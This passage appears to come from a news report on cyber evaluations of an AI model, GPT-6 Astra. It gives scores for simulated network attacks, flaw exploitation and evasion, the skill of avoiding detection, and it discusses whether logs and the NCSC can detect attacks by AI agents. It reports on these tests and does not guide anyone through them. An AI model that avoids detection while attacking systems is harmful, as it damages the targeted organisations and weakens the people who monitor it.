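Irregular also ran 22 shorter challenges, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. In evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, it scored 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%, even though it had become much better at getting past technical obstacles. An agent that overcomes obstacles by trial and error may even be easier to notice, because every failed attempt can leave a trace in a log. The NCSC also expects attacks like the one on Zero Energy to be detectable, though detection only helps an organization that responds in time.
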